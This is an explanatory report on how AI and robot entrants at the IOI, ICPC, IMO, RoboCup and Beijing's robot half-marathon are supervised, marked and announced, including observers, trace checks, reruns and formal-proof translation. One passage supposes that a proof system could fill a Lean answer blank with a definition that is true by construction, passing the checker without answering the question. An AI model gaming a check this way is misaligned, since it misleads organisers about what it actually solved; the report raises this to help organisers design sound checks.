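IOI's *International Committee Minutes of 9 February to 13 February Meetings* describe the planning for the next olympiad, in Tashkent. Tan intended to hold an AI contest there and run it more formally than in 2025. The secretary, J.P. Pretti, pointed out that the committee had not agreed to this. The scientific committee asked for clear requirements, and Niemelä said there had to be a clear plan by June. The committee then formed a working group of four of its members, including Tan and Niemelä, and expected to add one person each from the technical and scientific committees. Schrijvers was to stay informed because the AI entrants might have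 to pay the extra costs.

No official AI contest seems to have followed. The programme that IOI 2026 (2026) published in June doesn't list one, but this is weak evidence because the on-site company in 2025 worked at the same time as the students and needed no separate slot. NVIDIA's account of its own run is better evidence. Ginsburg reports that the system worked on the problems during the official contest, before they were public, and submitted its programs to the IOI's platform. But it was not an official contestant, and the IOI did not supervise the run. NVIDIA would probably have entered an official track if there had been one. The minutes of the August meetings would settle the question, but they do not appear to be public.

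NVIDIA's score of 535.4, the first by a machine to beat every student at an IOI, therefore has the same status as OpenAI's sixth place. The IOI's server limited the system to 50 submissions per problem and one per minute. NVIDIA says it also kept to the ban on internet access, but no independent observer watched the run. NVIDIA called it an "unofficial, unsupervised benchmark", which is close to the description the IOI had required of online entrants the year before.

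The run also shows that the scientific committee's plan would be hard to carry out. NVIDIA used up to 760 of its GB300 chips at once. Each can draw about 1.4 kilowatts, so the chips alone would need about a megawatt, before cooling. In Sucre, the building's power failed for 20 minutes during the first contest day and the backup generator did not work. The batteries could have kept the students' computers running for an hour and the contest servers for only half an hour. Olympiad hosts can't be expected to power and cool that many chips in the contest hall, so the on-site format needs a cap on hardware.

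The track would still be worth running with a cap. NVIDIA's smaller model, Nemotron-3-Nano-CC, passed the 2025 gold threshold in the company's own tests and uses about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters at each step. A model of that size fits on a single chip, but generating up to 1,000 candidate programs per problem, as NVIDIA did, takes many more chips. Companies with the best closed models would probably stay away, partly because they would have to bring their model files to a public hall.

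### The 2025 ICPC World Finals

The International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) is easier to grade than the IOI because a program either passes all the hidden tests or earns nothing. Teams of three students share one computer for five hours. Teams that solve the same number of problems are ranked by total time, and each wrong submission on a problem that a team eventually solves adds 20 minutes. According to CPHOF (2025), an archive of contest results, St Petersburg State University solved 11 of the 12 problems at the finals in Baku on 4 September 2025, and the University of Tokyo and Beijing Jiaotong University solved 10 each.

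OpenAI and Google both took part, under different arrangements:

| | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | 12 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
| How it took part | Through the on-site judge, the system that graded the contest | Remotely, starting ten minutes after the students |
| Models | GPT-5 and an experimental reasoning model | An advanced version of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think |
| Running code | Yes | Yes |

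Willison (2025) reproduces the companies' accounts. Google wrote that Gemini competed live under the ICPC's rules and five-hour limit, "under the guidance of the competition organizers". According to SQ Magazine, several Gemini agents worked on each problem, ran their code in terminals and revised it. Both companies' systems could run code, which was fair because the students could test their programs too, although a team has one computer and a company can test many programs at once.

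OpenAI's system got 11 problems right on the first submission and the hardest on the ninth, according to the announcement quoted in *DeepMind and OpenAI Win Gold at ICPC, OpenAI AKs*. Eight wrong attempts would add 160 minutes to a student team's penalty time, but this would not matter to a system that had solved one more problem than anyone else. GPT-5 and an unreleased experimental model both wrote solutions, and the experimental model chose which to submit. GPT-5 produced the 11 that were right first time, and the experimental model produced the twelfth. This does not show that GPT-5, which the public could use, had equalled the best human team on its own, because the experimental model may have rejected some of its wrong answers.

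The ICPC vouched for less than readers might infer from the scores. Its judging gave strong evidence that the programs were correct, because no marker had to interpret anything. The ICPC said on its website that OpenAI's models had solved the problems "under ICPC oversight", but a reader in a Codeforces discussion on jonathanirvings's blog wondered what this oversight had involved. Another guessed that Google's entry was a team of people using Gemini, while OpenAI's was completely automatic. Google's description contradicts this, but the guess shows that readers may speculate when an organiser does not explain what it checked. SQ Magazine quotes the ICPC's executive director, Bill Poucher, welcoming Gemini's gold-level results as a key moment, but his statement endorses the results without verifying them.

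An organiser that describes a machine entrant as "on site" should also state where the computers were, whether they had an outside connection and who watched the operators. OpenAI's programs went to the same judge as the students', but readers can't tell from this where the models ran or who could reach them. The IOI's on-site label was more informative because it covered internet access and human interaction.

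### What the checks cost and miss

| Check | What it can establish | Cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed network | Nobody outside helped, and the system did not search the web | Space, power and transport for the machines | Answers stored in the system, and which model is running |
| Observer | Nobody in the room gave hints or picked answers | One or two people per entrant each day, plus travel | People at the other end of a network connection |
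| Execution trace | What the system read, wrote and ran, and when | Software to search the trace, and expert time | Anything the entrant left out, including whole runs |
| Rerun by the jury | The system can reach about that score by itself | The computing cost of each repeat, and access to the model | Help too small to stand out from chance |

Supervision requires both a sealed network and an observer in the room. If the network is open, the observer can't see what happens at the other end, and if nobody watches the room, an engineer can type a hint into a disconnected machine.

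For companies that won't move their models, an organiser can send an observer to the office where staff run the system. The IOI did not do this for its four remote entrants. An observer would cost perhaps a few thousand dollars per company for the two contest days, a small part of a fee like the IOAI's. The observer should see the staff, their screens and the command that starts the run, and write down every intervention. This arrangement is weaker than a sealed room because people elsewhere in the company could still reach the system. But the observer would catch the restarts and choices that staff make under pressure, which are the most likely form of help.

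Traces are easy to collect but slow to read. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* reports that NVIDIA's entry at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad generated about 707 million tokens while finding its six proofs. At three quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, a person would need about 35,000 hours to read that much, or more than 17 years of full-time work. Jurors therefore have to search traces with software. They can match each submission to the moment the system produced it, list all text that came from outside the harness, and look for unexplained gaps in time. A sample of the reasoning behind the hardest solved problem is also worth reading, because human help would have been most valuable there.

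An entrant could also edit a trace after the contest, so the organiser can require a hash of the log every few minutes to reveal later changes. But an entrant could still paste in a human idea and label it as the model's before the log is hashed. If the jury can run the model, it can check for this by feeding the model the recorded text. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, so the jury can see how likely the model was to write those words. A long passage that a person wrote would usually look improbable. For closed models, the company would have to run this test itself, with someone watching. IOAI² relied heavily on traces because its entrants could be anywhere.

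A rerun is the most direct check on hidden human help, but a system's score varies from run to run. After the 2026 IOI, NVIDIA ran its model on the problems five more times using its standard procedure, which made fewer attempts than the live run. The scores averaged 521.72 and ranged from 495.0 to 545.8, so at least one was below the best student's 498.27. That range implies a standard deviation of about 22 points, so if a jury compared one contest score with the average of five reruns, chance alone could produce a difference of nearly 50 points. The jury would probably notice if a person had solved a 100-point problem for the machine, but not if they had solved only a 30-point part.

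Reruns of a large system are also expensive. If NVIDIA had used all 760 chips for both five-hour sessions, one rerun would take 7,600 machine-hours, or $38,000 at $5 an hour. Five reruns would cost $190,000, more than half of the IOI's yearly central sponsorship. The real figure is lower because 760 was the peak, but Ginsburg doesn't give the total. The mathematics entry used only 1,464 machine-hours, which would cost about $7,300 at the same rate. An organiser can make the entrant pay, and can announce before the contest that it will rerun one or two problems that it chooses. The announcement deters help on every problem, though the reruns can expose help only on the chosen ones.

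The jury has to rerun the same version of the model offline, because the solutions are on the web after the contest. It can't do this if the company won't release the model or has since changed it. Outsiders can at least test public models under similar conditions. Vals AI, for instance, gives each one the IOI's contest files in an isolated workspace with a C++ compiler. These tests can show what score a public model reaches, but not how an unreleased model earned its score. NVIDIA plans to release its contest model with instructions for running it, so anyone with enough chips could check the company's claim.

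An olympiad with a small budget should start with the submission limits and the IOI's two prescribed statements, which cost almost nothing, and add one sentence on the hardware used. It should next pay for an observer for each entrant. Full reruns are worth paying for when a result will decide a large prize or support a claim to have beaten every human contestant.

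## Grading the answers and announcing the result

Supervision can show how a system produced its answers, but the answers still need grading. At the IOI and the ICPC, a computer runs every program, whether a student's or a company's, on the same hidden tests. A wrong program can pass if the tests miss the case where it fails, but the organiser can add a test for that case and run all the programs again.

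AIMO brings most of this convenience to mathematics by asking only for whole numbers, but a correct number doesn't show whether the entrant had a good argument or got lucky. The IMO asks for proofs, which people have to read. 机器之心's *AI首次拿下IMO官方满分金牌，背后藏着一套自我纠错机制* (2026), a Chinese article about a machine entrant, lists faults that a fluent proof can hide, such as an unproved assumption, a step that fails at a boundary case, or a citation of a nonexistent theorem.

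Machine proofs need especially careful reading. Many systems generate several attempts and use their own checks to choose which to submit, so the remaining errors tend to be hard to see. OpenAI wrote of the First Proof problems that "correctness is hard to establish without expert review", and later withdrew one of its claims. Using a language model to mark the proofs could save an organiser money, but it would probably miss many of the errors that entrants' checks missed, because entrants use similar models to choose what to submit.

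### How the IMO marks its students

The IMO's *Regulations* call the marking process "coordination". Each answer earns a whole number of points from zero to seven. For each problem, the host country supplies a group of coordinators led by a problem captain. The jury, made up of the team leaders and a chair, approves a marking scheme for each problem before the exam.

After the exam, each team's leader and deputy leader mark their own students' answers, and the coordinators mark them independently. Two coordinators then meet the team's representatives to agree on a score. If they can't agree, the dispute goes to the problem captain, then to the chief coordinator and finally to the jury. For the host country's students, the leaders of the country that proposed the problem take over the coordinators' role, so the hosts don't mark their own team.

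Evan Chen, the US coach, was an IMO coordinator in 2024 and 2025 and described the work in *IMO 2024 and 2025* (2025), a blog post published under the name vEnhance. Coordinators first solve the problem themselves, then try to foresee every approach a student might take, because they have to write the marking scheme before they see any answers. Chen's 2024 problem was about a snail crossing a grid of hidden monsters. The team classified every optimal strategy, and most answers earned 0, 1 or 7.

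The 2025 team was less lucky. It spent a long time arguing about a deduction that Chen thinks no student incurred, and had nothing prepared for some mistakes that did occur, such as giving too low a value for the required constant because of a small, fixable slip. The scheme was also harsh, and several times Chen had to call over the problem captain to tell a leader, "yes, it's really this strict".

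Although outsiders can judge whether a proof is complete, they can only guess how many points an incomplete one would earn, because coordinators treat the marking schemes as internal documents. The problem-by-problem scores in IMO's *Team Score Distribution* show that partial credit is common. On Problem 3 in 2026, three of the six US students scored four points, presumably for reaching a similar stage.

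A point or two decided many medals in 2025, when the gold threshold was 35, the score for five complete solutions. Chen notes that 45 students tied on 35 and that everyone ranked from 9th to 90th had essentially solved five problems. According to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025), 67 of the 630 contestants won gold. So about 23 students had essentially solved five problems, as the best machines did, but missed gold by losing a point or more. If a strict marker had a 5% chance of finding something to deduct in each of a system's five proofs, the system's chance of keeping all 35 points would be 0.95⁵, or 77%. A claim of gold on that paper therefore depended on how strict the markers were.

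### Four kinds of grader in 2025

AI entrants at the 2025 IMO had their answers checked in four different ways.

| System | Who or what checked the answers | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini Deep Think | IMO coordinators | 35 points | Two sessions of 4.5 hours |
| OpenAI's experimental model | Three former IMO medallists | 35 points | Two sessions of 4.5 hours |
| Public models, run by MathArena | MathArena's own judges | 13 points for the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro | No exam clock |
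| ByteDance's Seed-Prover | Proof checkers, with IMO certification of the score | 30 points | Three days |
| Harmonic's Aristotle | Proof checkers | Five problems solved | Unclear |

Google had the strongest human markers. They knew the problems well, had just read hundreds of students' attempts, and, according to Google, applied the same criteria to its model. The IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, quoted in The Independent, confirmed the model's 35 points and said graders found the solutions "clear, precise and most of them easy to follow".

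OpenAI's three medallists marked each proof independently, and the company announced a score after all three agreed. The medallists were competent markers, but OpenAI had chosen them and they did not have the official scheme. This matters little for a complete proof, which should earn seven points under any sensible scheme. OpenAI also published its proofs so that anyone could check them. One person who did so, commenting on *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator*, an online post about the 2025 contest, thought both companies' answers to Problems 1, 4 and 5 would most likely get full marks, but described OpenAI's answer to Problem 4 as "talking its way around in circles" for a long time.

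MathArena recruited judges with experience of olympiad mathematics and gave them anonymous answers to mark out of seven. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13 points, below the bronze threshold of 19, and xAI's Grok 4 scored 5 points, or 11.9%. MathArena's judges also lacked the official marking scheme, but no model developer had picked them, and every model faced the same procedure. This makes MathArena's results the best of the four for comparing models, and the closest to the independent test that Tao wanted. They can't be combined with the companies' scores into one ranking, because the markers, the number of attempts and the amount of computing all differed.

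ByteDance, TikTok's owner, and Harmonic, a California start-up, used systems that write proofs in Lean, which software can check without relying on a human marker or the company. Lean's library covers olympiad geometry poorly, so both companies used separate geometry programs for Problem 2. ByteDance scored 30 points, 28 for four complete solutions and two for an unfinished fifth. People must have awarded those two points, because proof checkers give no partial credit. The company reported finishing the fifth proof after the deadline.

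### Stating the question for a proof checker

A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement means the same as the exam question. In 2024, people at Google translated the International Mathematical Olympiad problems into formal language by hand for its systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, which solved one problem within minutes and took up to three days on others. The mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers gave the result 28 points, one short of gold. In 2025, Google's model read the problems and answered them in English, which Willison considered much more impressive, partly because it needed no manual translation.

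Translation is especially awkward when a question asks for a value. Problem 6 in 2025 asked for the smallest number of rectangular tiles that someone can place on a grid of 2025 by 2025 squares so that every row and every column has exactly one uncovered square. The answer is 2112. A formal statement has to assert something, and a translator has three options:

- The translator can write that the minimum is 2112. This gives away the answer, which no AI system found that year.
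- The translator can write that a minimum exists. This is almost trivial to prove. Covering every square off the diagonal with its own small tile is one valid arrangement, and any nonempty collection of whole numbers has a smallest member. The proof never mentions 2112.
- The translator can leave a blank for the system to fill in before proving the statement. This is the best option, but the system could fill the blank with the formal equivalent of "the smallest number of tiles that works". Lean would accept this because it is true by definition.

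With the third option, the organiser therefore also has to check that the blank contains a real answer. For Problem 6, a rule that allows only digits would be enough. Other questions ask for all functions with some property, and a person has to judge those answers because it can be hard to tell whether a description of the functions answers the question or only restates it.

In 2024 Google's translators left the answers out of the formal problem statements. A language model proposed candidate answers, and AlphaProof tried to prove or refute them. This was fair, although the translators could still have helped the system unintentionally, for instance by choosing convenient definitions.

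Mistakes in the translation can be just as serious. Problem 3 in 2025 concerned functions f for which f(a) always divides bᵃ − f(b)^f(a), where all the numbers are positive and whole. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. If a translator used this subtraction, the condition would hold whenever the second term was larger, because every positive whole number divides 0. More functions would then qualify, and a system could produce a correct proof about a different problem.

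An organiser who accepts formal proofs should also have a coordinator mark the translation of each problem into formal language. This doesn't take long, because the formal statement of an olympiad problem may take 20 lines when its proof takes thousands. The organiser should reject any proof that adds assumptions, which software can detect.

### Whether Google's score was official

Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, wrote that IMO coordinators had "officially graded and certified" the model's results. Press reports used similar wording. GDN Online, for example, reported that Google had worked with the IMO to have its models graded and certified, while OpenAI had not officially entered.

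Some olympiad markers objected to such claims. sragavan99 called them "misrepresentations at best", because official grading would have to go through channels that all the officials endorsed, including those who led the problem setting and coordination. The coordinator who wrote the online post described company representatives walking around the closing party with laptops and asking coordinators to mark solutions on the spot. The coordinator pointed out that this process had no confidential marking scheme, no input from leaders, and no discussion with other coordinators and the problem captain to keep the marks consistent.

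The post doesn't name the companies with the laptops, so it isn't direct evidence about Google. Google's claim has better support than a conversation at a party, because the IMO's president publicly confirmed the score. But under the IMO's regulations the jury approves contestants' scores, and Google's model was not a contestant. A fair description is that official markers read Google's proofs and found five of them complete.

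Dolinar also said the IMO could not validate the companies' methods, including how much computing they had used, whether people had been involved, and whether anyone could reproduce the results. He added that a correct proof is valid whether a student or a machine produces it. The IMO's confirmation therefore covered only the answers, which outsiders could have checked themselves because both companies had published their proofs.

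Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who works on computer-checked proofs, made a more basic criticism, that nobody had written rules for the machines. According to the online post, there were indeed "no formal agreements or regulations or parameters governing AI participation". Buzzard's objection is better than the complaint about the word "officially". Better marking would not have fixed the problem, because nobody can certify that an entrant obeyed rules that don't exist. Chen thought that comparing people and machines by medals was "more distracting than helpful", and advised readers to try the problems themselves.

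### When to announce

OpenAI announced its result on 19 July 2025, the day of the students' closing ceremony. According to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, the announcement came right after the ceremony and before the party. Google waited until 21 July. Hassabis wrote that Google had respected the IMO board's original request to wait until independent experts had verified the official results and "the students had rightly received the acclamation they deserved".

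Noam Brown of OpenAI said that the company had spoken beforehand to a member of the IMO's board, who asked it to wait until after the ceremony, and that it had waited. Harmonic, however, said that the board had asked the participating companies to hold their results until 28 July. Google announced a week before that date, with permission. At least two versions of the embargo, and possibly three, were therefore in circulation.

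If Brown's account is right, OpenAI did what the board member had asked. It had not entered the contest, so it had no agreement to break. But an announcement a few hours after a ceremony still takes attention away from the teenage contestants, and sragavan99 complained that coverage of the olympiad had shifted to the machines. The IMO could have avoided most of this by giving every company the same date in writing, as the IOI did a few weeks later.

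### What changed in 2026

The IMO held its 2026 exams in Shanghai on 15 and 16 July, from 8:30 to 13:00 each day. Its regulations, last updated in December 2025, have no clause on machine entrants, so the public knows about the procedure for them mostly from the entrants and the press.

Xiaohongshu, the Chinese social media company also known as RedNote, entered a model called dots-note-3.0. 网易's *小红书大模型IMO满分夺金，第三题解法让冠军选手直呼优雅* (2026) reports that companies received each day's problems after the students had finished that day's exam, and had to submit answers as PDF files by a deadline. The model read the problems in English. Staff only kept the system running, and IMO markers from several countries graded the answers by the official standards. The length of the time limit is unclear. GMA Network mentions only "a specified time limit" and attributes the ban on human intervention to Xiaohongshu's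 own statement.

The markers gave each of the model's six proofs seven points. *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Richard Chen, 2026) reports that dots-note-3.0 was a test version of the lightest model in its family, and that the company promised to release it openly "in the near future". 机器之心 describes a cycle in which the model wrote several candidate proofs, looked for gaps in them and revised them. Problem 3 is a game in which two players cut and take pieces of wood. People usually turn it into a question about connections in a graph, but the model used induction. Markers therefore need to be able to judge an approach that the scheme did not foresee.

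The reports of perfect scores have quite different support:

| System | Reported score | Who marked it |
|---|---|---|
| Xiaohongshu's dots-note-3.0 | 42 | IMO markers |
| Huawei's Celia | 42 | The AFP report doesn't make this clear |
| Models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI | 42 each | Not stated; the investor Deedy Das ran them and announced the scores |

Only seven of the 666 students scored 42. The gold threshold was 29, according to British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2026 results* (2026), so any of these systems could have lost 13 points to strict marking and still earned gold. But Xiaohongshu could not have claimed to be the first with full marks under official marking if it had lost even one point.

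The 2026 arrangements were better. The organisers controlled when the companies saw the problems and when the answers were due, and IMO markers read at least one company's answers as part of a planned process. The first announcements that AFP knew of came about two days after the olympiad ended, so they didn't draw attention away from the students' closing ceremony.

But releasing the problems after the exam meant that a system with internet access could have found solutions before the deadline, because people usually post them on the web within hours. 机器之心 reports that dots-note-3.0 could run Python code, which students can't do, but doesn't mention internet access. The IMO could mostly fix this by sending companies the problems at 9:00, when the contestants' question period is over and the organisers let nobody else into the exam room. Companies would then have four hours before any student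 could publish a solution. The organisers would have to keep the problems from getting back into the exam room, but they already have to guard against that.

Other important facts still depended on the companies' own statements, including which model ran, whether anyone helped it, how many complete runs it made and how much computing it used. The IMO also doesn't seem to have published a list of AI entrants. Without one, two perfect scores could mean that two out of two companies succeeded or two out of 20. The IMO does publish students' low scores. Its results page for the 2026 US team shows, for example, that the team's only silver medallist scored zero on Problem 2.

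The IMO could add a rule for machine entrants without much difficulty. Its 2026 regulations already let deputy leaders sit the exam under conditions the host decides, without counting as participants. A similar clause could admit machines and refer to a page of conditions.

### What the result notice should contain

The organiser should publish one notice for all the machine entrants, instead of leaving each company to describe its own result.

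| Part of the notice | What it should state | Who vouches for it |
|---|---|---|
| Entrants | Every organisation that registered, with the exact system, including any that withdrew or submitted nothing | Organiser |
| Timing | When the organiser sent the problems and received the answers | Organiser |
| Marking | Who marked, which scheme they used, and whether they knew which answers came from machines | Organiser |
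| Scores | Points on each problem, including zeros | Organiser |
| Conditions | Tools, internet access, human help, number of runs, computing and cost | Entrant, except where someone checked |
| Answers | The full text as the organiser received it | Organiser |
| Embargo | The date, hour and time zone when anyone may announce a result | Organiser |

The last column keeps a company from presenting its own claims as official findings. A notice might read:

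> IMO coordinators awarded this entry 7, 7, 7, 7, 7 and 0 points. The organisers sent the problems at 9:00 and received the answers by 13:30 on both days. The entrant states that the run used 1,500 machine-hours and that nobody intervened in it. The organisers did not check either statement.

IOAI (2026) put open and proprietary models on one combined leaderboard. Other organisers should do the same and list every registered entry, including those that failed. A company that doesn't want to risk a public score of zero can stay out, but it has to decide before it sees the problems. If it registers and then withdraws, the notice should record the withdrawal.

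**Blind marking.** Markers can recognise a machine's answer because it is typed, whereas students write by hand in their own languages. With the students' permission, the organiser could hide the difference by having a sample of their solutions typed and translated, then mixing them with the machines'. If ten companies entered, they would submit 60 answers, compared with 3,996 from the 666 students. Chen's table marked about 100 students' answers to one problem in 2025 with time to spare, so 60 machine answers and 60 typed student answers would not be a great burden, although machine proofs can be long. The companies can pay for the extra work, provided the fee doesn't depend on the result.

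Some markers will still guess from the style which answers came from machines. The organiser can ask markers to guess and publish how often they were right. If they were nearly always right, the announcement shouldn't describe the marking as blind.

Machines have no team leader to argue for more points. A company's representative shouldn't attend the marking, because they would know which answers were the company's and could put pressure on the coordinators. Before the organiser publishes anything, each company could instead send one written appeal to a coordinator who had not marked its answers.

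An organiser can announce a machine's result in points instead of medals, because the score needed for a medal can change from year to year. The IMO sets its medal boundaries after the exam, according to how the students did. At most half of the contestants normally win a medal, with golds, silvers and bronzes in a ratio of about 1:2:3. ByteDance's 30 points reached the silver boundary in 2025 but would have reached gold in 2026. To compare machines with people, the organiser can also state how many students scored higher, lower and the same.

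The organiser should set the embargo date for announcing results when registration opens and put it in the entry agreement. The date should be at least a few days after the closing ceremony, which leaves time for marking and appeals. If a company announces early, the organiser can remove it from the results notice and refuse its entry the next year. The organiser can't impose these penalties on companies that never registered, but it can ask them to wait, and it should send them all the same written request.

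## Contests between robots, and between robots and people

A goal or a finishing time depends partly on the competitor's body, whereas a correct proof earns the same marks whether a student or a machine wrote it. Organisers who admit robots therefore need rules about the robots' bodies as well as about computing and help. A stronger motor, a better sensor or a fresh battery can decide a race, and a heavy robot can injure someone.

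RoboCup holds football matches between robots, Beijing runs a half-marathon for humanoid robots beside the human one, and drone-racing organisers have matched autonomous drones against champion pilots. Their organisers have had to settle much the same questions:

| What to rule on | What an entrant could do without a rule | A rule in use |
|---|---|---|
| Size and shape | Build a goalkeeper that fills the goal | RoboCup limits height and weight |
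| Speed and strength | Race on wheels | Beijing requires two legs |
| Sensing | Track the drone with cameras around the hall | Abu Dhabi's 2025 drone race allowed one camera and a motion sensor on board |
| Battery | Replace a tired robot with a fresh one | Beijing added ten minutes for each swap in 2025 |
| Remote control | Let a person steer | RoboCup bans it, and Beijing multiplied the finishing time by 1.2 in 2026 |
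| Safety | Run into people | Beijing puts barriers between robots and runners |

### RoboCup's aim and its leagues

RoboCup began in 1997, the year Deep Blue beat Kasparov. Its founders wanted a team of fully autonomous humanoid robots to beat the latest World Cup winners under FIFA's official rules by the middle of the 21st century. The founding text, which RoboCup Asia-Pacific reproduces, compares this timescale to the 50 years it says engineers took to get from the first aircraft to the Apollo missions, though the first Moon landing came 66 years after the first flight. Peter Stone, then RoboCup's president, told the BBC in *Can football-playing robots beat the World Cup winners by 2050?* that the goal was plausible, but he would not bet much either way.

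Success is also hard to define. *The human in the loop* (Rossi, Paetzel-Prüsmann and colleagues, 2024) points out that FIFA's rules don't restrict a player's size, shape or limbs. A team could use a goalkeeper as big as the goal, or a robot that fires the ball into the corner from a cannon, but nobody would be impressed. Chess and Go did not have this problem, because a win counted however the computer chose its moves.

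RoboCup's football leagues have each held something different equal:

| League | Players | What the rules hold equal |
|---|---|---|
| 3D Simulation | Simulated robots | The organiser's server supplies the bodies and the physics |
| Standard Platform, until 2025 | NAO humanoids, made by Aldebaran | Every team uses the same robot, unmodified |
| Humanoid, until 2025 | Humanoids of several sizes | Human-like bodies and senses, so no lidar (laser distance sensors) |
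| Middle Size | Robots on wheels | At most 50 × 50 × 80 cm and 40 kg |
| Humanoid Soccer, from 2026 | Humanoids that teams build or buy | Height and weight limits in each division |

Identical robots give the clearest comparison of software, as identical computers do in chess, but they prevent teams from improving the hardware. Limiting only the robots' size lets teams build better ones but makes it harder to tell why a team won. In simulation, teams don't have to buy or repair robots, but the rules depend on what the server can do. According to RoboCup (2026), its 3D simulation league had to return to an older penalty shoot-out format in 2026 because the server did not yet support the current one.

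### Playing without human control

RoboCup's (2024) draft 2025 rules for the Standard Platform League were designed to keep people out of play. Robots could communicate only with their teammates and with the GameController, a program that an official uses to send them the referee's decisions. Teams could not process data on outside computers. A robot could send its owners debugging data every two seconds, but the owners could not send anything back. At half-time the owners had ten minutes to swap robots or change programs, so they could still adapt the team once a match, much as a coach does.

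The GameController sends some messages to the robots late on purpose. When the referee whistles for kick-off, the GameController's message follows 15 seconds later. A robot that recognises the whistle can start at once, while one that relies on the network has to wait for the message. Before kick-off, the referee raises both arms to send the robots to their positions. In the top competition, the matching message came 45 seconds later, which is also the longest time robots get to walk there. The rule is clever because it rewards robots for seeing and hearing a human referee but still lets robots play if they can't do so yet.

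A robot penalised by the referee must stop moving until the penalty ends, except to stand up after a fall. A robot in an illegal position at kick-off goes to the side of the field, and one that stops responding to the GameController must leave the game. The harshest penalty is for sending too many messages between teammates. Each team could send 1,200 messages of up to 128 bytes in a 20-minute game, or about one a second for the whole team. A team that exceeded the limit finished with zero goals, whatever it had scored. Organisers can enforce this rule fairly because the GameController counts the messages and shows each team how many it has left.

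RoboCup has gradually moved its rules towards those of human football. In the Humanoid League's 2006 rules, it wrote that it intended to reduce the differences from FIFA's laws. By 2024 the league had modelled its rulebook on football's laws and marked each year's changes in colour so teams could see what they had to adapt to. In 2026 matches used the same ball as the human World Cup, according to *RoboCup 2026* (2026) by B-Human, a team run by the University of Bremen and DFKI, a German AI research centre.

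The rules don't always get stricter. The Standard Platform League had planned to lower its message limit in future competitions so that robots would communicate only when they had something useful to report. But when it merged into the new Humanoid Soccer League in 2026, the limit went up, which removed some of the pressure to be selective. B-Human responded by sending messages at regular intervals, according to its *Change Log 2026* (2026).

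That log, published with the team's code, shows that B-Human replaced all its walking, kicking and standing-up movements with ones the robots had learned by trial and error in training. Publication lets rivals start next year from a champion's level, as the open-source condition does in the ARC Prize and AIMO. According to the log, a wireless emergency switch can stop the robots at any time during practice. Organisers should allow such a switch in any event near people, provided it can only stop a robot, and should record each use.

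### The merged league and its first season

In 2025 RoboCup still held separate humanoid competitions for different robot sizes. Tsinghua University's team, Hephaestus, won the competition for adult-sized robots, beating China Agricultural University 5–3 in the final. This was the first Chinese title in that event (Global Times' *Chinese teams make historic breakthrough at RoboCup Humanoid League* (2025)). HTWK Robots from Leipzig won the competition for child-sized robots.

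RoboCup then merged the Standard Platform and Humanoid leagues. Alessandra Rossi, a RoboCup trustee, explained in Robohub's *Taking humanoid soccer to the next level* that the 2050 goal required a stronger focus on humanoid robots. The new league has three divisions, with limits that RoboCup's *Humanoid Soccer League* (2026) sets out:

| Division | Height under | Weight under | 2026 champion |
|---|---|---|---|
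| Small | 110 cm | 15 kg | Invic, Wuhan University |
| Middle | 125 cm | 25 kg | B-Human |
| Large | 190 cm | 80 kg | Hephaestus, Tsinghua University |

Hephaestus won its final 6–2, according to Tsinghua University (2026). *Robots swept RoboCup 2026, and they're coming for the human World Cup* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that all three champions used robots from one Chinese manufacturer, Booster Robotics. Teams could have built their own, but the best ones bought the same brand, which gave them much of the hardware equality that the Standard Platform League used to require. In the Middle Division final of the 2026 German Open, both teams used the Booster K1, so better software is the most likely explanation for B-Human's 6–1 win over HTWK Robots.

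Most matches in 2026 had three robots a side. On 5 July, B-Human beat HTWK Robots 4–0 in what RoboCup's *While the World Watches Soccer, Robots Made History in Incheon* (2026) calls the first 11-a-side match between humanoid robots. It was a demonstration game. B-Human had to write a faster method of assigning positions because its usual one was too slow for ten field players. The match shows that two full teams of humanoids can now play each other, but not how they would do against people.

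### Robots against RoboCup's trustees

Each year the winners of RoboCup's Middle Size League, whose robots have wheels, play a team of the RoboCup Federation's trustees. According to Rossi and colleagues, the robots scored their first goal in 2014 and have scored several since, but the trustees had never lost as of 2024. Playing the same kind of opponent every year is an inexpensive way to follow progress, but the trustees are not professional players and their team can change from year to year, so a robot win would be weak evidence that the 2050 goal is close.

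Safety is the main obstacle to tougher matches. A Middle Size robot can weigh 40 kg and move at 4 metres a second. If a collision stops it in a hundredth of a second, the average force is

F = mv/t = 40 × 4 / 0.01 = 16,000 newtons

or about the weight of 1.6 tonnes. Padding that stretched the stop to a tenth of a second would cut the force to 1,600 newtons. The league already requires bumpers, but it designed them for collisions between robots. The usual camera system also can't see anything above the robot's own height of 80 cm, so it sees only the lower part of an adult.

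Cautious robots create a different problem, because people who know that a robot will always give way can run straight at it and take the ball. Rossi and colleagues note that some drivers already behave more recklessly around self-driving cars for this reason. But sensible people won't play against a robot that takes the same risks as a human defender. Rossi and colleagues suggest that a robot could weigh the danger of each move against its benefit and adapt to how rough its opponents are. The organiser would still have to decide how much danger is acceptable and get the human players' consent to it.

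### Beijing's half-marathon

Beijing E-Town, an industrial district, held its first half-marathon for humanoid robots in April 2025. Entrants had to look human and move on two legs. According to Beijing Municipal Government's *World's First Humanoid Robot Half Marathon to Be Held in Beijing E-Town!*, teams could run their robots autonomously or by remote control, change batteries, and replace the whole robot for a ten-minute penalty.

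For 2026 the organisers tried to reduce human control of the robots. Zhou (2026), reporting for Xinhua, describes their question as how robots could become more than "remote-controlled toys". Remote control was still allowed, but operators had to stay in vehicles, according to Beijing Municipal Government (2025), and the organisers multiplied those teams' times by 1.2. About 40% of the teams chose autonomous navigation. Robots and people started together on the same route, separated by barriers or strips of greenery, and the robots had three hours and 40 minutes to finish.

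| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Teams | 20, of which six finished | More than 100 |
| Winner | Tiangong Ultra | Flash, in the autonomous category |
| Time | 2:40:42 | 50:26 |
| Average speed | 7.9 km/h | 25.1 km/h |

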